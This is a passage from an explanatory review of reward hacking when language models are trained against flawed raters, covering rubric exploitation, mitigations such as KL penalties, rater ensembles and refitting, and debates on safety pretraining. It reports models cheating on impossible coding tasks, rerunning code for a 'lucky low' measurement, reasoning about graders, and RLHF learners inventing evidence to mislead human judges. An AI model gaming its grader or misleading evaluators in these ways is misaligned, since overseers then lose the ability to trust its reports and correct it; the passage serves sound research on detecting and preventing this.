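The GLM-5 developers also removed the KL penalty from reasoning training so the learner would improve faster. On general tasks, they guarded against a rater's poor preferences partly by adding answers written by human experts, because training only on what models write and prefer tended to produce verbose, formulaic text.

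*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubrics in the training of several other production models, but notes that developers often document them only partly. *AgentOmnia* gives a little more detail about choosing a rater. Its developers thought average accuracy alone could hide the failures that matter most in training, so they compared candidates on five other measures.

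A smarter rater wouldn't remove every problem with rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained learners on medical and scientific questions and checked the results with three frontier judges from different model families. With weak raters, the learners' scores rose sharply, but the frontier judges didn't confirm the gains. The learners exploited the raters' mistakes, such as giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion. Stronger raters reduced this exploitation. But where the rubric left out important faults, even strong judges that followed it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training.

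Frontier developers report some remaining reward hacking, mostly without linking it to a particular rater. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for coding tasks that had no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of them, or 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent, or 37.5 per cent with that instruction. In another test, Mythos Preview reran the same code until it got a lucky measurement, and recorded a plan to "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". These rates come from tasks designed to elicit cheating, so they don't show how much cheating Anthropic's raters rewarded during training.

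Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's growing speculation about its graders as the most concerning trend in its training. A learner can reason about its grader only to work out what the task requires, but the same reasoning could help it find the grader's mistakes. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still has sections on awareness of graders and on reward hacking in training.

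That card's description of training names the sources of text and the values Anthropic wants the model to have. It also mentions workers who compare answers and test the model for weaknesses. But it doesn't name the automated raters or explain how Anthropic divides the reward between checks and judgement. The Chinese reports are more open about methods, but they don't give the raters' false-positive rates over the course of training or how often the developers had to repair a rater.

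## Training when no rater is smart enough

Flawed raters make the method impractical unless developers can keep the damage small. They can try training less against the rater, combining several raters, correcting the rater during training, or removing it from the training loop.

### Limiting how far the learner moves

A KL penalty or early stopping leaves the rater unchanged but gives the learner less opportunity to exploit it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that developers need the penalty because reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, even when developers refit them during training.

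The penalty holds back rare skills as much as rare flaws. In the earlier example of a flawed answer overrated by 10 points, raising τ from 1 to 2 cut the answer's final share from 69 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The same change would cut the share just as much if the answer were a new and much better solution that deserved its score. A strong penalty therefore suits training that brings out something the learner already does fairly often, but is a poor fit for training meant to teach something new.

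Best-of-n sampling sets a firmer limit. A flawed answer can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, so one round makes it at most n times as common, however badly the rater overrates it. FAR.AI suggests training a model to imitate the selected answers, so that it doesn't have to draw n samples every time someone uses it. With n at 16, a flaw that starts at 1 in 10,000 reaches at most 0.16 per cent after one round. If the developer repeats the sampling and training, the limit rises to 2.5 per cent after two rounds and 34 per cent after three.

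Early stopping needs no such limit on each round, but the developer has to know when to stop. Suppose training follows the reinforcement learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, and write x for the distance travelled divided by the distance at which true reward peaks. The formula for the curve then simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{gain at } x}{\text{gain at the peak}} = x\,(1-\log x)$$

Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85 per cent of the best possible gain. Stopping at 1.5 times the peak distance keeps 89 per cent, but stopping at twice the peak distance keeps only 61 per cent. So a rough estimate of the peak would be enough, at least where this curve applies.

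The rater's own score gives no such estimate, because it keeps rising past the peak. A developer without a gold rater can ask experts to check samples of the learner's answers, but small declines are hard to detect. If about 70 per cent of answers are correct and the experts check 400 from each of two training checkpoints, the difference between the results has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. For a decline of 2 percentage points to equal two standard errors, they would have to check about 4,200 answers from each checkpoint. They would need fewer if they used the same problems both times.

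FAR.AI warns that using a check only to decide when to abort a run, or which settings to change, still puts some optimization pressure on it. A developer who tries 20 runs and keeps the one that scores best on the check is partly selecting for runs that score higher than they should.

### Several raters instead of one

Combining raters helps when they make different mistakes. If only one of three raters overrates the flawed answer by 10 points, averaging their scores reduces the flawed answer's advantage to 3.3 points. With τ at 1, that answer then makes up about 0.3 per cent of outputs instead of 69 per cent. Using the lowest of the three scores removes the advantage completely, but a single harsh rater can then lower a good answer's score.

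None of these rules removes an error that all the raters share. Suppose three raters each accept 10 per cent of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.1 per cent. But if 2 per cent of wrong answers fool all of them for the same reason, and their other mistakes are independent, all three accept about 2.05 per cent. The shared error then accounts for about 97 per cent of the wrong answers that get through. Adding seven more raters with the same error barely lowers the total, and training would steer the learner towards the wrong answers that fool them all.

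Language models are likely to share blind spots, since they learn from much of the same text and often from one another's outputs. For example, the invented policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1. Differences between models can also give less protection than they seem to. The attacker that beat KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, but FAR.AI reports that a Go player on its team adapted the attack after a few games of trial and error and then often beat Leela Zero. A learner trained against a group of raters also gets to practice by trial and error against all of them.

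FAR.AI recommends combining helpers that work by different methods, such as one that searches for inputs that make the main system misbehave and another that examines its internal workings. Developers get a warning if at least one helper isn't fooled. FAR.AI adds that attacks often transfer between models and that a system could blend several attacks into one output, so agreement among the helpers proves little.

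The warning is more reliable if that helper has no effect on the reward. FAR.AI advises developers to keep the main system from querying any helper that training doesn't need, and to keep the helper's results out of training. For example, a developer could train the learner on scores from two judges and use a third only to check its progress. If scores from the first two rise steadily but scores from the third don't, a person should read the learner's answers.

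### Correcting the rater during training

Developers can also repair the rater during training. They pause training, have people label a sample of the learner's latest answers, and refit the rater with those labels before resuming. If the learner has found an exploit, it should turn up in the sample, where people can rate it poorly.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests adding a rollback. After refitting the rater, the developer returns the learner to its last saved version and trains it again, repeating this until people approve of the result. The rollback removes habits the learner acquired from mistaken rewards. This method tolerates a rater that falls for a new trick, as long as the same trick stops working after the rater is refitted. Comparing the learner trained on the old rater with the one trained on the new rater may also reveal exploits that nobody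 had noticed.

The experiment by Beigi and colleagues gives a reason to roll back, because their learner returned to cheating much faster than it had first learned to. Correcting the rater had suppressed the cheating without fully removing what the learner had learned. Gleave expects his version to need many more labels than ordinary repair.

A debate below the FAR.AI post was mainly about the number of labels needed. A commenter named Ryan argued that flaws in the rater make training less efficient but don't stop it from working. When the learner finds a flaw, people see and label the resulting answers, and the next version of the rater scores them correctly. The rater only has to reflect people's preferences about what the current learner writes, and each new batch of labels allows a little more training. On this view, the learner's answers must not fool the people labelling them. Ryan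 also thought that larger models need fewer labels, so the problem should shrink as models improve.

Gleave accepted much of this but thought the number of labels could become enormous. Suppose a rater's flaws consist of combinations of 20 features that an answer may or may not have, which makes about a million possible combinations. A few dozen corrections might be enough if each one teaches the rater about a feature in general, but people may need to supply a million if each one teaches it about only a single combination. In that case, Gleave wrote, developers might as well drop the reward model and let people score the learner directly. Deliberately training models against attacks still leaves them vulnerable, and he saw no reason to expect the repairs that happen in ordinary training to work better.

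Ryan replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback is popular with companies, and that its need for labels doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Gleave suspected that it succeeds on tasks the model has already learned from human text, where feedback mostly has to show which task people want. Teaching the model a new ability would take so much more training that people couldn't keep up. Ryan wasn't convinced that superhuman performance requires teaching new abilities. He argued that a model may already have to be smarter than people to predict what they write, and that feedback could then bring that ability out.

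They also disagreed about how much harm an exploit does before someone corrects it. Ryan expected a hacked reward model to produce a less useful product, which companies would have a strong incentive to fix. Gleave mainly worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily might strengthen a part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or make it harder to detect.

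Ryan and Gleave continued the discussion in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), by Gleave, McLean and colleagues. By then Gleave mostly agreed that, in the ordinary case, a flawed rater is a problem of label efficiency. At worst, he thought, the learner would jump from one exploit to the next and become useless, but probably not very dangerous. They still disagreed about tasks too complex for people to judge. Ryan thought the same argument covered debate and similar methods, while Gleave thought it fails once people can no longer tell that an answer is an exploit. Gleave raised the possibility of a rater that answers "I don't know" when an input looks like an attack. He called this a hard problem, though plausibly easier than making the rater fully robust.

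### Noticing an exploit in time

Correction works if people find and fix each flaw before the learner's use of it does serious damage. How much time they have depends on how fast the flaw spreads. If every step multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by g, the number of steps it takes to go from a share s₁ of outputs to a share s₂ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\log g}\,\log\frac{s_2/(1-s_2)}{s_1/(1-s_1)}$$

People who check 200 answers have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a flaw that affects 1 per cent of outputs. From that point, the flaw takes about 94 steps to reach half of all outputs if g is 1.05, but only about 18 if g is 1.3. Checking every 50 steps would usually catch the flaw in time if g is 1.05, but could easily be too late if g is 1.3.

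Developers can pause training until people have labelled answers and the rater has been refitted. Slow labelling then takes time and money, but it doesn't give the learner extra training steps in which to exploit the rater's flaw. A pause helps only once someone has noticed the flaw, though, and people may read a flawed answer and approve it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this more likely. They trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and they trained it against reward models fitted to human judgements. The other wrote programs, and they rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend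 to check programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and could run the programs on tests of their own. The researchers knew the right answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
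|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The learners' answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first reading experiment, people judging the trained learner did worse than chance. The learner had started to quote selectively, invent evidence and build consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some were wrong but still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

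A developer would use these same human labels to correct the rater. On the reading task, people approved about two thirds of the trained learner's wrong answers, so a rater refitted to their labels could keep rewarding the exploit. Human approval would also be a poor guide to when to stop training, because it rose while accuracy stayed flat.

But the evaluators made each judgement in three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The correct answers in the dataset came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could do the task given enough time. Labels of that quality would take at least 15 times as much labour as a single three-minute judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore show that hurried human labels can fail even with small learners, but people with more time might still be able to correct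 those learners. Their experiment didn't test the harder case of a learner whose errors escape experts with plenty of time.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the misleading answers that came out of ordinary training. It did no better than chance, although the same method had been almost perfect at recognising a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code when it saw a trigger. A detector's success on a deliberately trained fault is therefore weak evidence that it will find faults that arise from ordinary training.

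Developers can also reduce the number of flaws that people have to catch by letting the learner report broken tasks. When a task has no honest solution, perhaps because someone forgot to supply a file, every rewarded answer is an exploit. Reporting the problem gives the learner an honest way to finish. To prevent false reports from becoming the new exploit, the developer can require each report to name a problem that a program can check, such as the missing file, and reward the report only if the program confirms the problem.

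### Schemes that give the learner less reason to exploit the rater

Repair is necessary because the learner gains by fooling the rater. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares several training schemes by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit a helper system, such as the rater. Ability depends on the compute available to search for an exploit and on what the main system can find out about the helper, which can range from a rough idea of how it works, to the chance to try inputs on it, to a copy of its weights.

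| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar methods | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated imitation of a model working with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Checking the system with separate auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

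The ratings are subjective, and FAR.AI made them before Google DeepMind's experiment showed that a critic trained with the learner could slow reward hacking. But they show something the debate over smart raters tends to miss, that a system with little ability to fool its helper can be riskier than a system with much more, if only the first is rewarded for fooling it.

In the fourth scheme, the clearest example, a model first learns to imitate people. It then answers harder questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones, and the next model learns to imitate the combined answer. The model is well placed to fool its copies because it shares their weaknesses, but doing so wouldn't help it, since a bad answer from a copy only makes its own answer worse. The remaining danger is that a sub-question accidentally triggers a mistake, which can spoil everything that depends on the reply.

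An auditing tool gets a medium rating for incentive, even though it gives no reward, because a developer whose expensive model fails an audit is more likely to adjust the training and try again than to discard the model. Each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes without being any better.

Training a model to imitate people removes most of the incentive, but according to FAR.AI, the model then performs at most about as well as those people, and a frontier developer has no much smarter model for it to imitate instead.

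### Labelling first and training afterwards

Dearnaley proposes instead to use the rater before training, not during it. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, he recommends safety pretraining, a name he takes from a 2025 paper by Maini, Goyal and colleagues. Developers gather or generate a very large set of texts that show both good and bad behaviour. Automated systems label the passages, and developers first train the model on the text with the labels included. The finished model can write in either way, so developers have it continue from the label for good behaviour. They keep the bad examples because the model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

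Write ℓ for the label attached to text y in context x, and D for the labelled dataset. The model learns by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x,\ell)\big]$$

This loss is smallest when π(y|x,ℓ) equals the proportion of such texts in the data. A mislabelled passage's influence is therefore roughly proportional to its share of the dataset, and generating more text like it does not lower the loss.

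Suppose 5 per cent of the passages show bad behaviour, and an automated labeller marks 20 per cent of the bad passages and 95 per cent of the good ones as good. Then about 1.1 per cent of the passages labelled good are bad, and a model that reproduces the data faithfully will behave badly about 1.1 per cent of the time when the developers ask for good behaviour. If the same labeller supplied the reward in online training, its 20 per cent error rate could be enough for the learner to end up mostly exploiting those errors on tasks it rarely does properly.

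Dearnaley thinks that behaviour much less reliable than this would still be useful. If a model acts well 90 per cent of the time, developers could combine several copies through voting, debate and cross-checks. A majority of three copies would be right 97 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. But copies of one model would share most of their mistakes, as similar raters do, so the improvement could be much smaller.

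As evidence, he cites the paper by Maini and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Korbak and colleagues. He reports that in both, putting the examples into pretraining consistently beat adding them later by fine-tuning, by significant margins, and that both found it more effective to train on labelled good and bad behaviour together. These comparisons support his advice about when to introduce the examples, but they can't show that the rater should be removed, because they don't compare safety pretraining to reinforcement learning with a carefully maintained rater.

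Correcting the data is slow because developers have to find the remaining failures, work out which texts encouraged them, edit the dataset and train again. Repeating the pretraining of a frontier model for every correction would be very expensive, so Dearnaley suggests experimenting with fine-tuning first, then applying only what works to pretraining.

### Whether the strongest capabilities need reinforcement learning

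A commenter objected that this plan doesn't help if reinforcement learning turns out to be the only way to build very capable systems, because avoiding it would then mean never building them. The commenter's example was an AI system that thinks of an original business, founds it and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Nobody can collect examples of an idea that no one has had, and founders don't write down every thought that led to a decision.

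Dearnaley replied that developers could turn whatever rater the reinforcement learning would have used into a classifier that only decides whether behaviour is good enough. They would use it to label a large set of examples like the behaviour they want, train a model on the results, and ask the finished model for the "good" kind. He claimed that this would work as well as reinforcement learning and be more predictable. He said it would fail only if developers had no other way to produce suitable examples. The commenter thought they had no other way, because no existing dataset would contain an original business plan.

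The commenter also asked how anyone could build a superhuman player of a newly invented kind of chess without reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that a chess program from before 2017 would probably manage it after a small change to its rules, because it searches through possible moves. The first commenter conceded the example but thought the point would have held for a variant of Go. Reinforcement learning therefore isn't the only way to discover new behaviour, although the chess program searches using exact rules, which a company founder doesn't have.

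Dearnaley eventually agreed that reinforcement learning makes some things easier, and said he was unsure whether anything strictly requires it. He still made the narrower claim that using reinforcement learning to align a model smarter than people is unlikely to be safe. For the business example, he suggested first building an assistant for chief executives and learning from its records, or taking a system capable enough to generalise and training it on easier tasks.

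His recipe also protects less when the examples come from the learner. If the learner solves a task honestly once in 1,000 tries and cheats undetectably once in 10, a classifier that accepts both will produce a "good" set in which 99 per cent of the examples are cheats. Online training with an accept-or-reject judge would give about the same result. Labelling in advance helps here mainly because the dataset is fixed, so developers can inspect it before any model learns from it, spend longer on each example and throw out a batch that looks wrong. They also avoid the later rounds of training, in which the learner would find new exploits.

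Developers could use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, label the outputs slowly and carefully, and train a fresh model on the best ones. People would use this second model, which would never have trained against a rater scoring its outputs during training. It would still learn from any exploit that the labellers missed.

### Errors that labels still pass on

Some mistakes do more harm than their share of the data suggests because they follow a pattern. If labellers consistently prefer answers that agree with the user, a model trained on the dataset will learn to flatter, much as it would if trained with a reward model. One commenter made this argument against Dearnaley's proposal, writing that training on examples chosen because people like them should give results similar to rewarding the model for what people like.

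Labels can also fail in situations the dataset doesn't cover. Another reader asked what happens when a system considers a new plan that resembles neither the good examples nor the bad ones. Dearnaley answered that capable models usually extend such categories better than simple classifiers, but not perfectly, and that people have the same problem. He suggested including in the dataset many examples of AI systems that treat very unfamiliar actions as harmful until they have evidence otherwise.

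Whether an action is harmful may also depend on who takes it. The same reader gave the example of an email urging a politician to act on climate change. Sending it might be fine for a system of human ability, but not for one that can foresee that the email will distract the politician from regulating AI. A label that was correct for the people or weaker models in the dataset could therefore be wrong for the more capable model trained on it.

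A model that keeps learning after its release may reinterpret what it was taught, for example by counting AI systems like itself as "people", or adopt new goals as steps towards old ones. One commenter thought this could undo good initial training. The labels would then have to remain correct after the system had changed in ways the labellers never saw.
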